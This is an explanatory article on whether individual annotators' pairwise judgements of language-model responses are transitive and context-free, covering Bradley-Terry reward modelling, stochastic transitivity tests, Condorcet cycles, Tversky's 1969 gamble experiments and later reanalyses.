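# Context effects and intransitivity in individual annotators' pairwise comparisons

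## What a pairwise comparison is assumed to measure

In a pairwise comparison, a person reads two responses to the same prompt and says which is better. Developers of language models collect large numbers of these judgements from annotators, people they pay or ask to judge responses. They use the comparisons to rank finished models and to train a reward model, which gives any response a single score. Developers then use the reward model to choose among a language model's outputs or to train a language model, a process usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

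Turning choices into scores makes sense only if an annotator's choice between two responses depends only on those two responses and chance. Psychologists have had reason to doubt this since 1969, when Amos Tversky reported that some people's choices among gambles formed cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. Other experiments have found context effects, which are changes in the choice between two options caused by something other than the options themselves, such as the presence of a third option, an item seen earlier, or how the question was asked.

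### A task from the annotator's side

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one such task in detail. The dataset, which NVIDIA released for anyone to use, contains about 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators.

The annotator sees a prompt, often the end of a longer conversation, and two responses from two different language models, each around 1,700 characters long. Under the guidelines, she rates each response from 1 to 5 for correctness, coherence, complexity of language, verbosity and overall helpfulness. She may check facts with a search engine but may not ask a chatbot. She then compares the responses by choosing one of six options, which run from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other. She can't choose a tie, but she can declare that neither response is valid. She adds a sentence or two to explain her choice.

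Three to five annotators do this independently for each pair. Wang and colleagues keep the three annotations closest to each other, discard the pair if those three differ by more than two steps, and otherwise average them. A pair that averages zero stays in the published data but is not used in training.

Other teams collect preferences in different formats. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert describes other formats: an eight-point scale without a tie that Anthropic used for early Claude models, a five-point scale with a tie, and a simple thumbs up or down. He points out that the number of steps and the presence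 of a tie are design choices that change the data. He reports that almost everyone then reduces the answer to "chosen" and "rejected".

### From choices to scores

The standard rule for getting from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every response has a score *s*, and the chance that an annotator picks A over B is

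P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

The difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds of choosing one response over the other. Suppose A has a score of 2, B a score of 1 and C a score of 0. Then A beats B in 73% of comparisons, B beats C in 73%, and A beats C in 88%. A one-point gap means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and a two-point gap means the square of that, about 7.4 to 1. Adding ten to every score would not change these figures, because the formula uses only the differences between scores.

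Training uses the same formula to fit scores to annotators' choices. The reward model is typically a language model with a final layer that outputs one number. It scores each response in a pair, and the formula converts the two scores into a probability for the choice the annotator made. The penalty is minus the logarithm of that probability. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if she chose B. Training adjusts the network to lower the total penalty over tens of thousands of pairs, which raises the scores of chosen responses and lowers those of rejected ones, most strongly where the annotator's choice had a low predicted probability.

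A Bradley-Terry probability of 73% that A is preferred to B can describe variation between annotators or within a single annotator. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) describes the first interpretation. It assumes that each response has one true utility, that each annotator's personal biases shift her view of it, and that she always picks the response that looks better to her. If the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution, these assumptions produce the Bradley-Terry formula. A normal distribution produces the closely related Thurstone model. The only chance element is then which annotator gets the task. But the Bradley-Terry formula also matches a choice rule from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, which can be applied to a single person who picks A 73 times out of 100 and B the other 27.

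Suppose 73% of answers to a comparison favor the same response. Annotators might have fixed preferences that differ, or each annotator might choose that response with probability 0.73. An annotator who sees the pair twice would always repeat her answer in the first case, but only 61% of the time in the second (0.73 squared plus 0.27 squared). Two different annotators would agree 61% of the time in both cases, so agreement between annotators, the figure developers usually publish, doesn't distinguish the two cases. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which could mean that they had consistent but different preferences, or that they had similar preferences but answered inconsistently. Only retest agreement, the share of repeated comparisons in which the same annotator makes the same choice again, separates these explanations.

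### What one score per response takes for granted

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the requirements: preferences are transitive, a single number determines them, only the difference between two numbers matters, and there are no annotator effects. An example shows what these require of a single annotator. A prompt asks for an explanation of why the sky is blue, written for a ten-year-old. Response A is brief and plain, B is longer and livelier, and C is the longest and most complete.

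The annotator needs a stable ordering of the responses, one that she brings to each comparison and that stays put.

An annotator prefers A to B on Monday, and prefers A to B again on Friday when shown the same screen.

The annotator's ordering must also be transitive, meaning that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Otherwise no set of numbers can reproduce her preferences, because if A's number is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, then A's must be higher than C's.

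> An annotator prefers the brief answer to the lively one, and the lively one to the complete one. She must therefore prefer the brief answer to the complete one.

Ordinary training data can rarely reveal intransitivity. HelpSteer3-Preference has two responses for each prompt, and a cycle needs at least three. The InstructGPT contractors saw more than two, but they ranked them. A contractor who ranks nine responses cannot produce a cycle among the 36 resulting pairs, even if she would have done so when judging each pair separately. Sun and colleagues note that a typical reward-modelling dataset compares each response with another only once. The absence of reported cycles in such datasets is therefore no evidence that annotators' preferences are transitive.

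Independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA, is the assumption that adding an option leaves the ratio of the choice probabilities of the others unchanged.

An annotator who picks A 2.7 times as often as B when only those two are on the screen is assumed to keep that ratio when C is added, whatever share of her choices C takes.

Under Luce's rule, if responses A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, A gets 67% of the choices, B 24% and C 9%. The ratio of A to B is the same as when only those two are shown. This property, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), matters when annotators choose among more than two responses, or when developers use scores from pairs to predict such a choice. It clearly fails when two of the responses are near-duplicates.

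Finally, the choice must not depend on the order of presentation or on the format of the question.

An annotator who prefers A to B is assumed to pick A whether it appears on the left or the right, and to give A the higher mark out of five.

A position effect is a tendency to choose the response in a particular place, whatever its content. The HelpSteer3 guidelines build the condition about format into the task. They instruct annotators to base the strength of their preference on the difference between the two helpfulness ratings, so that a difference of 0 to 1 goes with "slightly better" and 1 to 2 with "better". This makes the data more consistent, but annotators whose ratings and choices would naturally disagree have to reconcile them, so the published data cannot show how often such disagreements would occur.

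The classical justification for reducing preferences to a number is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s, which assumes transitivity and a few similar conditions. Lambert writes that "essentially none" of these conditions hold in RLHF, because preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, and can be intransitive when the material is complex. He is probably right that violations exist, but he doesn't say how large they are, and a reward model can still work despite many small ones.

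### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

People do not always make the same choice twice, so a definition of transitivity that one inconsistent choice can violate is of little use with real data. The usual solution goes back to the economists Block and Marschak. As *CurmElo* describes it, they count A as preferred to B if a person chooses A at least half the time. Transitivity then becomes a condition on these percentages. The condition comes in several strengths, and *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, a study of how roundworms choose between odours, gives the formulas.

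Suppose an annotator picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that she pick A over C at least 50% of the time. Moderate stochastic transitivity requires at least 70%, the smaller of the two figures, and strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 80%, the larger. The Bradley-Terry model is stricter than any of these. It allows only one value, about 90%, because the odds of picking A over C must equal the odds of picking A over B multiplied by the odds of picking B over C.

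An annotator who picks A over C 60% of the time thus passes the weak test and fails the strong one. No Bradley-Terry scores reproduce her three percentages, but her choices are not circular, and the order A, B, C still describes them. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used to select outputs only needs to get the order right, in which case a failure of strong stochastic transitivity may do little harm. But if she picks C over A more than half the time, she fails the weak test too, and every possible ranking contradicts at least one of her majority choices.

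### Error, context and disagreement

If a dataset contains both the judgement that A is better than B and the judgement that B is better than A, the contradiction could have any of three distinct causes.

When two judgements of the same pair disagree, the cause could be random error. An annotator may have misread a line or found the responses too close to call. Sun and colleagues, drawing on psychological work on judgement, assume that such errors are more likely the closer two responses are in quality. These errors go in both directions and average out as judgements accumulate. The cause could also be a systematic context effect, for example if B was on the left the second time and the annotator tends to favour the left. Collecting more judgements with the same layout doesn't remove this effect and only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Or the judgements could come from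 two people who want different things, each of whom is consistent.

Repeating the question unchanged reveals random error, changing one feature of the set-up reveals a context effect, and putting the same question to other people reveals disagreement. A collection of single judgements from many annotators allows none of these tests. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists intransitivity and differences between annotators as distinct violations of the Bradley-Terry model, and cites a proof that the mixture of annotator types cannot be recovered from pairwise choices alone. Recovering it requires rankings of three or more responses.

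Disagreement between annotators is especially easy to mistake for individual inconsistency when the pooled comparisons form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet found in the eighteenth century, when he studied voting, that majority preferences can form a cycle even if every voter ranks the options consistently. The same can happen with three annotators who each have a consistent order.

| | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
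|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 (order A, B, C) | A | B | A |
| Annotator 2 (order B, C, A) | B | B | C |
| Annotator 3 (order C, A, B) | A | C | C |
| Majority | A, 2 to 1 | B, 2 to 1 | C, 2 to 1 |

The majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, though no single annotator holds all three preferences. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these nine choices gives all three responses equal scores, so it predicts 50% for every pair, while the data show 67%.

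Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, use the same example with thirds of a population in place of single annotators. They prove that, barring ties, scores that respect every majority preference exist if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. With three responses, about 6% of the possible mixtures of orders produce a cycle, and the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. These probabilities assume that annotators' rankings come from a random process, so they don't estimate how often cycles occur in a real team that works from shared guidelines. The cycles arise even though Liu and colleagues assume that every annotator has a strict, transitive ranking.

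Scores can fit exactly only if the log odds around the circle sum to zero. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states this check in general form. In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the log odds are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and −2 for C over A, which sum to zero. In Condorcet's case each step has odds of 2 to 1, and the log odds sum to about 2.1. The check detects the misfit but does not show whether it arose between people or within one person.

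Pooling can hide a cycle as well as create one. If two annotators rank A over B over C, and a third prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, the majorities are 3 to 0 for A over B, 3 to 0 for B over C, and 2 to 1 for A over C. The pooled order is transitive even though one of the three annotators is not. So the presence or absence of a cycle in pooled data is not enough to show whether any individual annotator is intransitive.

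Even one person's repeated choices can pool different preference orders. Suppose an annotator's order shifts with her mood, so that she ranks the options A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A another third, and C, A, B the rest. Her preferences are transitive at every moment, but over many repeats she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each, which violates weak stochastic transitivity. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, distinguish this standard from the random preference model, which requires only that some mixture of transitive orders could have produced the choices. Under that model, P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) must not exceed 1 for any three options. This annotator's choices give exactly 1, so they satisfy the model. If each of her majorities had been 70%, the result would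 have been 1.1, and no mixture of transitive orders could have produced her choices.

*Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applied this test to choices among five items, with up to 15 choices for each of the ten pairs. It found that people with damage to that part of the brain often changed their minds, but their preferences were still transitive.

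### Retrieved or constructed

Statistical treatments of pairwise comparisons rest on conflicting views of what an annotator does when she answers. One view is that she already has a preference and reports it with some error. Sun and colleagues assume this when they give each response one fixed utility, and under this assumption it makes sense to collect more labels when the labels are noisy.

The opposing view, which psychologists associate with Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, is that people often have no existing preference and construct one when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this view to annotation. Its main example is the preference reversal that Lichtenstein and Slovic documented in 1971, in which people choose gamble A over gamble B but put a higher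 price on B. If people already had a preference between the gambles, both questions should produce the same ranking. Ghafouri and colleagues also distinguish constructed preferences from non-attitudes, which are answers that people with no opinion give out of politeness or because the form requires a choice, as a six-step scale without a tie does.

Both views are less absolute than that summary suggests. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that genuine preferences exist and can be recognised because they last over time, survive rewording, predict what people do, and fit with the person's other attitudes. They also take seriously the objection that models trained by RLHF work well in practice. They reply that the artifacts may be harmless in typical use, or that evaluations may contain the same artifacts and so not reveal the damage. The objection still has some force, because if annotators' choices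 contained nothing stable, a reward model could not learn anything from them that carried over to new prompts. But it doesn't establish how much of each choice is stable, or that the habits that carry over to new prompts are preferences worth learning.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* sharpens that last point with the case of a hurried annotator who falls back on the more concise answer or the more familiar format. Her choices can be repeatable, transitive and a perfect fit for the Bradley-Terry model, yet her scores would differ from the ones she would give after careful reading. Consistency is therefore good evidence that an annotator's choices aren't noise, but weak evidence that they reflect a considered preference.

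The two views make different predictions about what happens when something irrelevant changes. If annotators report stable preferences with random error, changing the order on the screen or the wording should not affect their average choice. If they construct preferences on the spot, the average should shift in a predictable direction. The political scientist John Zaller takes a middle position, in which people hold many considerations and draw on a sample of them each time. When the sampling is haphazard, the result looks just like random error, and when the context brings the same considerations to mind every time, it looks like construction. Experiments with gambles, consumer goods and machine-written text bear on both views, because the experimenters repeated a choice or changed its context and recorded whether the answer changed.

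## Tversky's 1969 gambles and how cycles can arise

By the late 1960s, several experimenters had asked people to choose between pairs of options, and none had found a significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, suggested that they had lacked a theory of where cycles should appear. He started from a decision rule that can produce cycles, built a set of options on which it would, and then looked for people who followed the rule.

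### The rule and the gambles

Tversky's rule has the name "lexicographic semiorder". A dictionary is lexicographic because it orders words by their first letters and turns to the second letters only to break a tie. In a semiorder, small differences count as ties. A person who uses the rule to choose between two options proceeds as follows:

1. Compare the options on the more important attribute.
2. If they differ by more than some threshold, choose the better one on that attribute and stop.
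3. Otherwise ignore the difference and choose the option that is better on the second attribute.

This can be a sensible way to choose. Tversky gives the example of an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that IQ scores are unreliable. The employer treats two applicants within three points of each other as equally bright and takes the more experienced one.

For his main experiment he used five gambles, each of which paid a single prize or nothing.

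| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each step down the table adds 1/24 to the chance of winning and takes 25 cents off the prize. Suppose someone cares most about the chance of winning but ignores differences of up to 2/24. The chances for a and b differ by 1/24, so she ignores the difference and takes a, which has the larger prize. The chances for b and d differ by 2/24, so she takes b for the same reason. The chances for a and d differ by 3/24. That is too much to ignore, so she takes d for its better chance of winning. She has now chosen a over b, b over d, and d over a.

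The number of cycles depends on a person's threshold, the largest difference in the chance of winning that she ignores. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, find that five of the ten possible sets of three gambles produce a cycle with a threshold of 2/24, and three do with 1/24 or 3/24. A person who ignores no differences ranks the gambles by chance of winning, and a person who ignores all of them ranks the gambles by prize, so neither produces a cycle.

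### What the participants chose

Tversky put each gamble on a card, with the prize as a number and the chance of winning as the black part of a disc. The card didn't give the probability as a number, so participants could compare prizes exactly but had to judge the chances by eye. He expected some of them to overlook a difference of 1/24 in the chance of winning.

He first screened 18 Harvard undergraduates. Each chose three times between every pair of neighbouring gambles and three times between a and e. To continue, a student had to favour the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs but favour e over a, where favouring a gamble meant choosing it at least two times out of three. Eight students passed. A student who tossed a coin for every choice would have had about a 16% chance of passing, so about three of 18 such students would have passed.

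The eight participants came back once a week for five weeks. In each session they made each of the ten possible comparisons four times, which gave 20 choices per pair in total. Tversky randomised the order and the left-right position, and mixed in pairs of unrelated gambles to make earlier answers harder to remember. After each session, each participant played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

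Participant 1 chose the row gamble over the column gamble this often:

| | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 75% | 70% | 45% | 15% |
| b | | 85% | 65% | 40% |
| c | | | 80% | 60% |
| d | | | | 85% |

A lexicographic semiorder with a threshold of 2/24 predicts all ten of these majorities. The participant usually took the larger prize when the gambles were one or two steps apart and the better chance when they were three or four steps apart. The clearest cycle involves a, c and e. The participant chose a over c 70% of the time and c over e 60% of the time, but a over e only 15% of the time.

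Six of the eight participants had majorities that violated weak stochastic transitivity, and every violation went in the predicted direction. Random choices should have produced violations in both directions. Tversky also ran a likelihood ratio test on each participant. It compares the probability of the choices under the participant's own percentages with their probability after every percentage that breaks transitivity is set to 50%. For Participant 1, those percentages were 45%, 40% and 15%. The test statistic was 11.8. If the participant's preferences were transitive, it would be that high less than 1% of the time. The choices between a and e contribute 10.8 of the 11.8.

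On this test Tversky rejected weak stochastic transitivity for five of the eight participants, though later statisticians have disputed that count. He concluded that some people's choices are intransitive in a consistent and predictable way, and that momentary fluctuation can't explain this. Participant 4 described the rule almost exactly in an interview afterwards. Asked whether it might lead to intransitive choices, the student replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

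In a second experiment Tversky replaced the gambles with imaginary college applicants. Each had percentile scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility, and the applicants with higher intellectual scores had lower scores on the other two. He told 36 undergraduates that intellectual ability mattered most but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. Fifteen passed a similar screening. Tversky estimated each student's threshold from the screening choices and gave that student five new applicants with scores spaced to fit the threshold.

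These students chose the applicant with the lower intellectual score in 140 of 180 comparisons between neighbouring applicants, but in only 2 of 45 between the two extremes. About 31% of the sets of three applicants produced a cycle, compared with 20% under the best-fitting transitive probabilities and 30% under the lexicographic semiorder. Each student compared each pair only three times, so the evidence about any one student is much weaker than in the gamble experiment. No student had noticed the cycles. When shown them, one student first thought they were a mistake, but after hearing the rule called it a reasonable way to choose.

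### The additive difference model

The lexicographic semiorder throws information away, but people can also produce cycles while using all the information they have. Tversky's more general account is the additive difference model. A person compares two options one attribute at a time, decides how much each difference is worth, and adds up the results. She prefers A to B if

φ₁(u₁(A) − u₁(B)) + φ₂(u₂(A) − u₂(B)) + … > 0

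Here u₁(A) is how good A seems to her on the first attribute, and the function φ₁ converts a difference on that attribute into an advantage. A larger difference always gives a larger advantage, and swapping A and B reverses the advantage's sign but not its size.

If every φ is a straight line, the sum splits into a total for A minus a total for B. Each option then has its own score, and preferences must be transitive. Add a logistic rule that turns the difference in totals into a probability, and the result is the Bradley-Terry model. If some φ is curved, the sum may not split in this way. Tversky proved exactly when transitivity survives:

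- With one attribute, it always does.
- With two attributes, it does only if both functions have the same shape, apart from a change of units.
- With three or more attributes, it does only if every function is a straight line.

The lexicographic semiorder is an extreme case, in which one function stays at zero until the difference passes the threshold.

A made-up example illustrates both versions. Three chatbot answers to the same question each contain 20 factual statements.

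| Answer | Correct statements | Readability out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 17 | 9 |
| B | 18 | 6 |
| C | 19 | 3 |

The annotator cares most about accuracy, but she knows she could have misjudged a single statement, so she ignores a difference of one correct statement. She picks A over B because A is more readable, and B over C for the same reason. But C has two more correct statements than A, which is enough for her to pick C over A.

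Now suppose she weighs every difference. Each point of readability is worth 1 to her. One extra correct statement is worth 2, but two are worth 8, because a second error makes her distrust the whole answer. A beats B by 3 to 2, B beats C by 3 to 2, and C beats A by 8 to 6, so her choices still form a cycle. If two extra correct statements were worth only 4, A would beat C by 6 to 4 and the cycle would disappear.

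With circular choices like these, the answer a developer picks as best through successive comparisons depends on the order of the comparisons. If the annotator compares A with B first and then compares the winner with C, C wins. Starting with B and C leads to A, and starting with A and C leads to B. Tversky made the same point about selecting job applicants.

Responses from language models usually differ in more than two ways, so the strictest of Tversky's three conditions applies, and any curvature violates it. But the theorem guarantees only that a cycle exists somewhere among all possible options, so the few responses that an annotator compares may well not include one.

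Tversky also argued, but did not test, that the way options are displayed affects how people compare them. He expected people to be more likely to form an overall value for each option when they see options one at a time, and more likely to compare differences when they see them attribute by attribute. If he was right, asking annotators to judge each response as a whole before comparing should make cycles less likely.

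Tversky's data fit gradual weighing better than a sharp threshold. Participant 1 chose the larger prize 81% of the time for gambles one step apart, then 65%, 43% and 15% as the gap widened, with no sudden drop. Ranyard and colleagues compared a threshold model, which predicts a sudden drop, with an additive difference model, in which the preference for the larger prize weakens steadily. The additive difference model fitted six of the eight participants well, and for five of those six it fitted significantly better than the threshold model.

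### What the screening leaves open

Tversky wrote that he was asking whether anyone could produce reliable cycles, and under what conditions, rather than whether human preferences are transitive in general. Screening doesn't undermine that test, because a participant who passes can still turn out to be transitive over the next 20 rounds. But the result of five out of eight can't be used to estimate how common cycles are, because Tversky selected those eight students for signs of the pattern, designed the gambles to produce it, and never gave the other ten the full experiment.

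The spacing of the gambles also mattered. Tversky gave 36 new students the screening choices with three sets of gambles. With the original set, 13 met the criterion. When he doubled the gaps between the chances of winning, only 6 did, about as many as would be expected if the students had chosen by tossing a coin. When he narrowed the gaps between the prizes, 8 did.

In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) gave Tversky's gambles to about 1,400 people without screening them. One version used prizes 100 times as large. After allowing for random error, the researchers estimated that between 1% and 5% of participants who saw the chance of winning as a number were truly intransitive, compared with about 6% of those who saw only a pie chart. By Tversky's looser screening criterion, between 8% and 24% of participants counted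 as intransitive, depending on the group, compared with 44% and 36% in his two samples.

Two earlier replications had found rates of 33% and 36% by that criterion, so the gap isn't unique to Tversky's laboratory. Birnbaum and Gutierrez suspected that small differences were harder to see on separate paper cards than in aligned charts on a screen. Most people were transitive when they could read the numbers, but for an annotator, finding a factual error in a long response is more like comparing unlabelled discs than reading printed percentages.

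### Lotteries designed to produce cycles

*Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) bases its lotteries instead on a paradox that the mathematicians Steinhaus and Trybula described in 1959. The paper's fourth set of lotteries, each with three equally likely payouts, illustrates the paradox.

| Lottery | Payouts | Average |
|---|---|---|
| X | £15, £15, £3 | £11.00 |
| Y | £10, £10, £10 | £10.00 |
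| Z | £27, £5, £5 | £12.33 |

X pays more than Y two times out of three, Y pays more than Z two times out of three, and Z pays more than X five times out of nine. Anyone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. That can be the right policy, for instance for a broker whose bonus depends only on beating a rival portfolio.

Butler and Pogrebna gave ten such sets, plus a control set of a more familiar kind, to 100 unscreened students at the University of Warwick. Each student made all 33 pairwise choices twice, with other tasks in between, and played one decision for real money. In the fourth set, 59% of the students produced a cycle the first time and 60% the second time. The average over the ten sets was 26.5%, compared with 6% in the control set.

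The average is less impressive than it looks. Three pairwise choices have eight possible patterns, two of which are cycles, so a student who chose at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time. The 60% in the fourth set is much harder to attribute to randomness. Butler and Pogrebna calculate that even a person who switches at random between transitive orders can't produce cycles more than about 30% of the time.

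The repeated choices are also better evidence than the average. With 100 students and ten sets, there were 1,000 chances to produce the same cycle twice. Random choice would produce about 31 such repeats, and the students produced 117. The students who changed their answers least between rounds also produced more cycles, an average of 6.2 out of a possible 20, compared with 4.6 for the rest. If carelessness were the main cause, the less consistent students should have produced more cycles.

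Most cycles ran the opposite way from the paradox, however, so the theory behind the design doesn't explain them. In the fourth set, majorities preferred Y to X, Z to Y, and X to Z. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, estimated that, after allowing for error, about 18% of students had this reversed cycle in an average set and 51% had it in the fourth. He found convincing evidence of it in three of the eleven sets and rejected the idea that students were simply picking the likelier winner. Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, accepted that the reversed cycles were more convincing. He noted that the original paper had left the direction open because the lotteries also resembled those in classic preference-reversal experiments, where cycles usually run in the reversed direction.

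The students also ranked all three lotteries in each set, a format that can't produce a cycle. In the fourth set they had picked Z over Y in 129 of 200 pairwise choices, but in 97 of those cases they ranked Y above Z when X was also in the list. They kept only 25% of these preferences when the format changed, whereas across the ten sets they repeated 68% of their choices when they saw the same pair again.

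A small change to the payouts removed most of the cycles. Butler and Pogrebna's eighth set has the same Y as the fourth, but X pays £15, £15 or £5 and Z pays £30, £3 or £3. The same 100 students produced 119 cycles in 200 attempts with the fourth set but only 42 with the eighth, which is fewer than random choice would give.

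## The reanalyses of Tversky's data: telling a cycle from noise

A person with a transitive ordering can still produce a cycle by misjudging one of the three comparisons or changing her mind between them. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, gives the example of a choice between gold coins weighing 100 and 105 grams. Anyone would want the heavier coin, but people who lift each coin once mistake the lighter for the heavier about 20% of the time. A cycle among three such coins would not show that people sometimes prefer less gold. Critics raised the same objection to Tversky's cycles among gambles, and researchers have been reanalysing his data since 1985 to settle it.

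### How often error alone produces a cycle

Write p(AB) for the chance that a person picks A over B. Three choices can form a cycle in two ways: A over B, B over C and C over A, or all three the other way round. If the choices are independent, so that an error in one makes an error in another no more likely, the chance of a cycle is

P(cycle) = p(AB) × p(BC) × p(CA) + p(BA) × p(CB) × p(AC)

Someone who tosses a coin for every choice produces a cycle 25% of the time. Suppose someone else ranks A above B above C and follows that order 80% of the time on every pair. A wrong answer on only A and C produces a cycle, with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 12.8%. Wrong answers on only the two neighbouring pairs produce the opposite cycle, with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 3.2%, for a total of 16%.

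If every pair has the same error rate e, the formula simplifies to e(1 − e). An annotator reverses her answer to a repeated question with probability 2e(1 − e), because she has to err exactly once in two attempts. Error alone should therefore produce cycles half as often as reversals. An annotator who contradicts herself on 32% of repeated comparisons would form a cycle in about 16% of sets of three even if her preferences were transitive. The figure is lower if A and C are easier to tell apart than the neighbouring pairs. For example, it is 7% if the error rate is 20% on the neighbouring pairs and 5% on A and C.

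Birnbaum and Gutierrez point out that transitive people who make errors can produce a surplus of cycles in the predicted direction. In the 80% example, one direction is four times as common as the other. Such a surplus therefore doesn't prove intransitivity, although some researchers have treated it as proof.

Changes of mind can produce even more cycles than coin-tossing. Suppose that before each choice a person picks one of the transitive orders ABC, BCA and CAB at random, and then follows it. She chooses A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A, so the formula gives a cycle in a third of all sets of three choices.

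### Two tests on choice percentages

Weak stochastic transitivity is the rule that p(AC) must be at least ½ if p(AB) and p(BC) both are. It is appropriate for a person with one fixed preference order and an error rate below 50%, because her majority choices will match that order, but not for a person whose order changes.

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) illustrates this with a professor who always picks the meeting place closer to where she is teaching that day. Depending on the day, she ranks the places ABC, BCA or CAB, so she fails the test even though each day's ranking is transitive.

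Regenwetter and colleagues prefer to test the random preference model, whose condition is called the triangle inequality:

p(AB) + p(BC) − p(AC) ≤ 1

It holds for any mixture of transitive orders because it holds for each order separately. Within one order, each statement counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. If A is above B and B is above C, then A must be above C, and the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. In any other order, at most one of the first two statements is true, so the sum can't exceed 1. A person who switches between orders gets an average of these sums, which can't exceed 1 either, so the professor passes.

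A person can also pass weak stochastic transitivity and fail the triangle inequality. In the same illustration, another professor picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. His majority choices are transitive, but the sum is 1.1. If he always chose the closer place, he would pick A over C at least 80% of the time.

Birnbaum objects that this test does not account for mistakes. A professor with one fixed order and error rates of 10%, 10% and 30% would produce these percentages. Birnbaum also describes a person who follows one cycle in 66 rounds out of 100 and the opposite cycle in the other 34. Her choices are intransitive in every round, but her percentages give 0.66 + 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.98, which passes the test.

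| What the person does | A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the order ABC, errs 20% of the time | 80% | 80% | 80% | passes | 0.80, passes |
| Alternates equally among ABC, BCA and CAB | 67% | 67% | 33% | fails | 1.00, passes |
| Keeps the order ABC, errs 10%, 10% and 30% | 90% | 90% | 70% | passes | 1.10, fails |
| Alternates between opposite cycles, 66 to 34 | 66% | 66% | 34% | fails | 0.98, passes |
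| Keeps one cycle, errs 20% of the time | 80% | 80% | 20% | fails | 1.40, fails |

The person who alternates among three transitive orders and the person who alternates between two cycles have almost identical choice percentages. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to know which choices each person made in the same round. According to Birnbaum, no usable record survives of the individual choices Tversky's participants made.

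### The true-and-error model

Birnbaum and Gutierrez use repeated questions to estimate the error rate. Their true-and-error model assumes that a person has a fixed set of true preferences during a session, which may or may not be transitive, and that each pair of options has its own error rate, e, below 50%. A person who answers a question differently the second time must have erred exactly once. The share of reversals is therefore 2e(1 − e), whatever people truly prefer. For example, a reversal rate of 32% implies an error rate of 20%.

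The next step is to estimate how many people truly prefer A to B. If that share is p, the share who choose A both times is

P(A twice) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

With an error rate of 20%, 4% of people who don't prefer A would still choose it twice by mistake. The estimated share of people who truly prefer A is therefore zero if 4% of all respondents choose it twice, and half if 34% do.

The same reasoning applies to cycles, because an accidental cycle rarely happens twice. Suppose 1,000 people answer three questions twice, with a 20% chance of error on each answer. If all of them have transitive preferences, about 160 will produce a cycle in the first round, but only about 17 will produce the same cycle in both. If 100 of them have circular preferences instead, the first-round count rises only to about 196, while the number who repeat their cycle more than doubles, to about 42. Repeated cycles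 are therefore much better evidence of circular preferences than the number of cycles in a single round.

Birnbaum, Navarro-Martinez and colleagues (2016) explain in *Risky Decision Making* that researchers can also apply the model to one person who answers each question twice in each of many sessions. The model then estimates how often that person held each set of preferences, so it can distinguish someone who switches between transitive orders from someone who switches between cycles.

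### Tversky's eight participants again

Tversky rejected weak stochastic transitivity for five of his eight participants. In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne found a mistake in his test. He had compared his statistic with the chi-square distribution, which doesn't apply here because the best-fitting transitive percentages lie on the boundary of what transitivity allows, with some at exactly 50%. With a corrected test, Iverson and Falmagne could reject weak stochastic transitivity for only one participant. Regenwetter and colleagues counted more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years and fewer than 25 of this correction. Iverson later co-wrote a Bayesian reanalysis that supported Tversky's conclusion.

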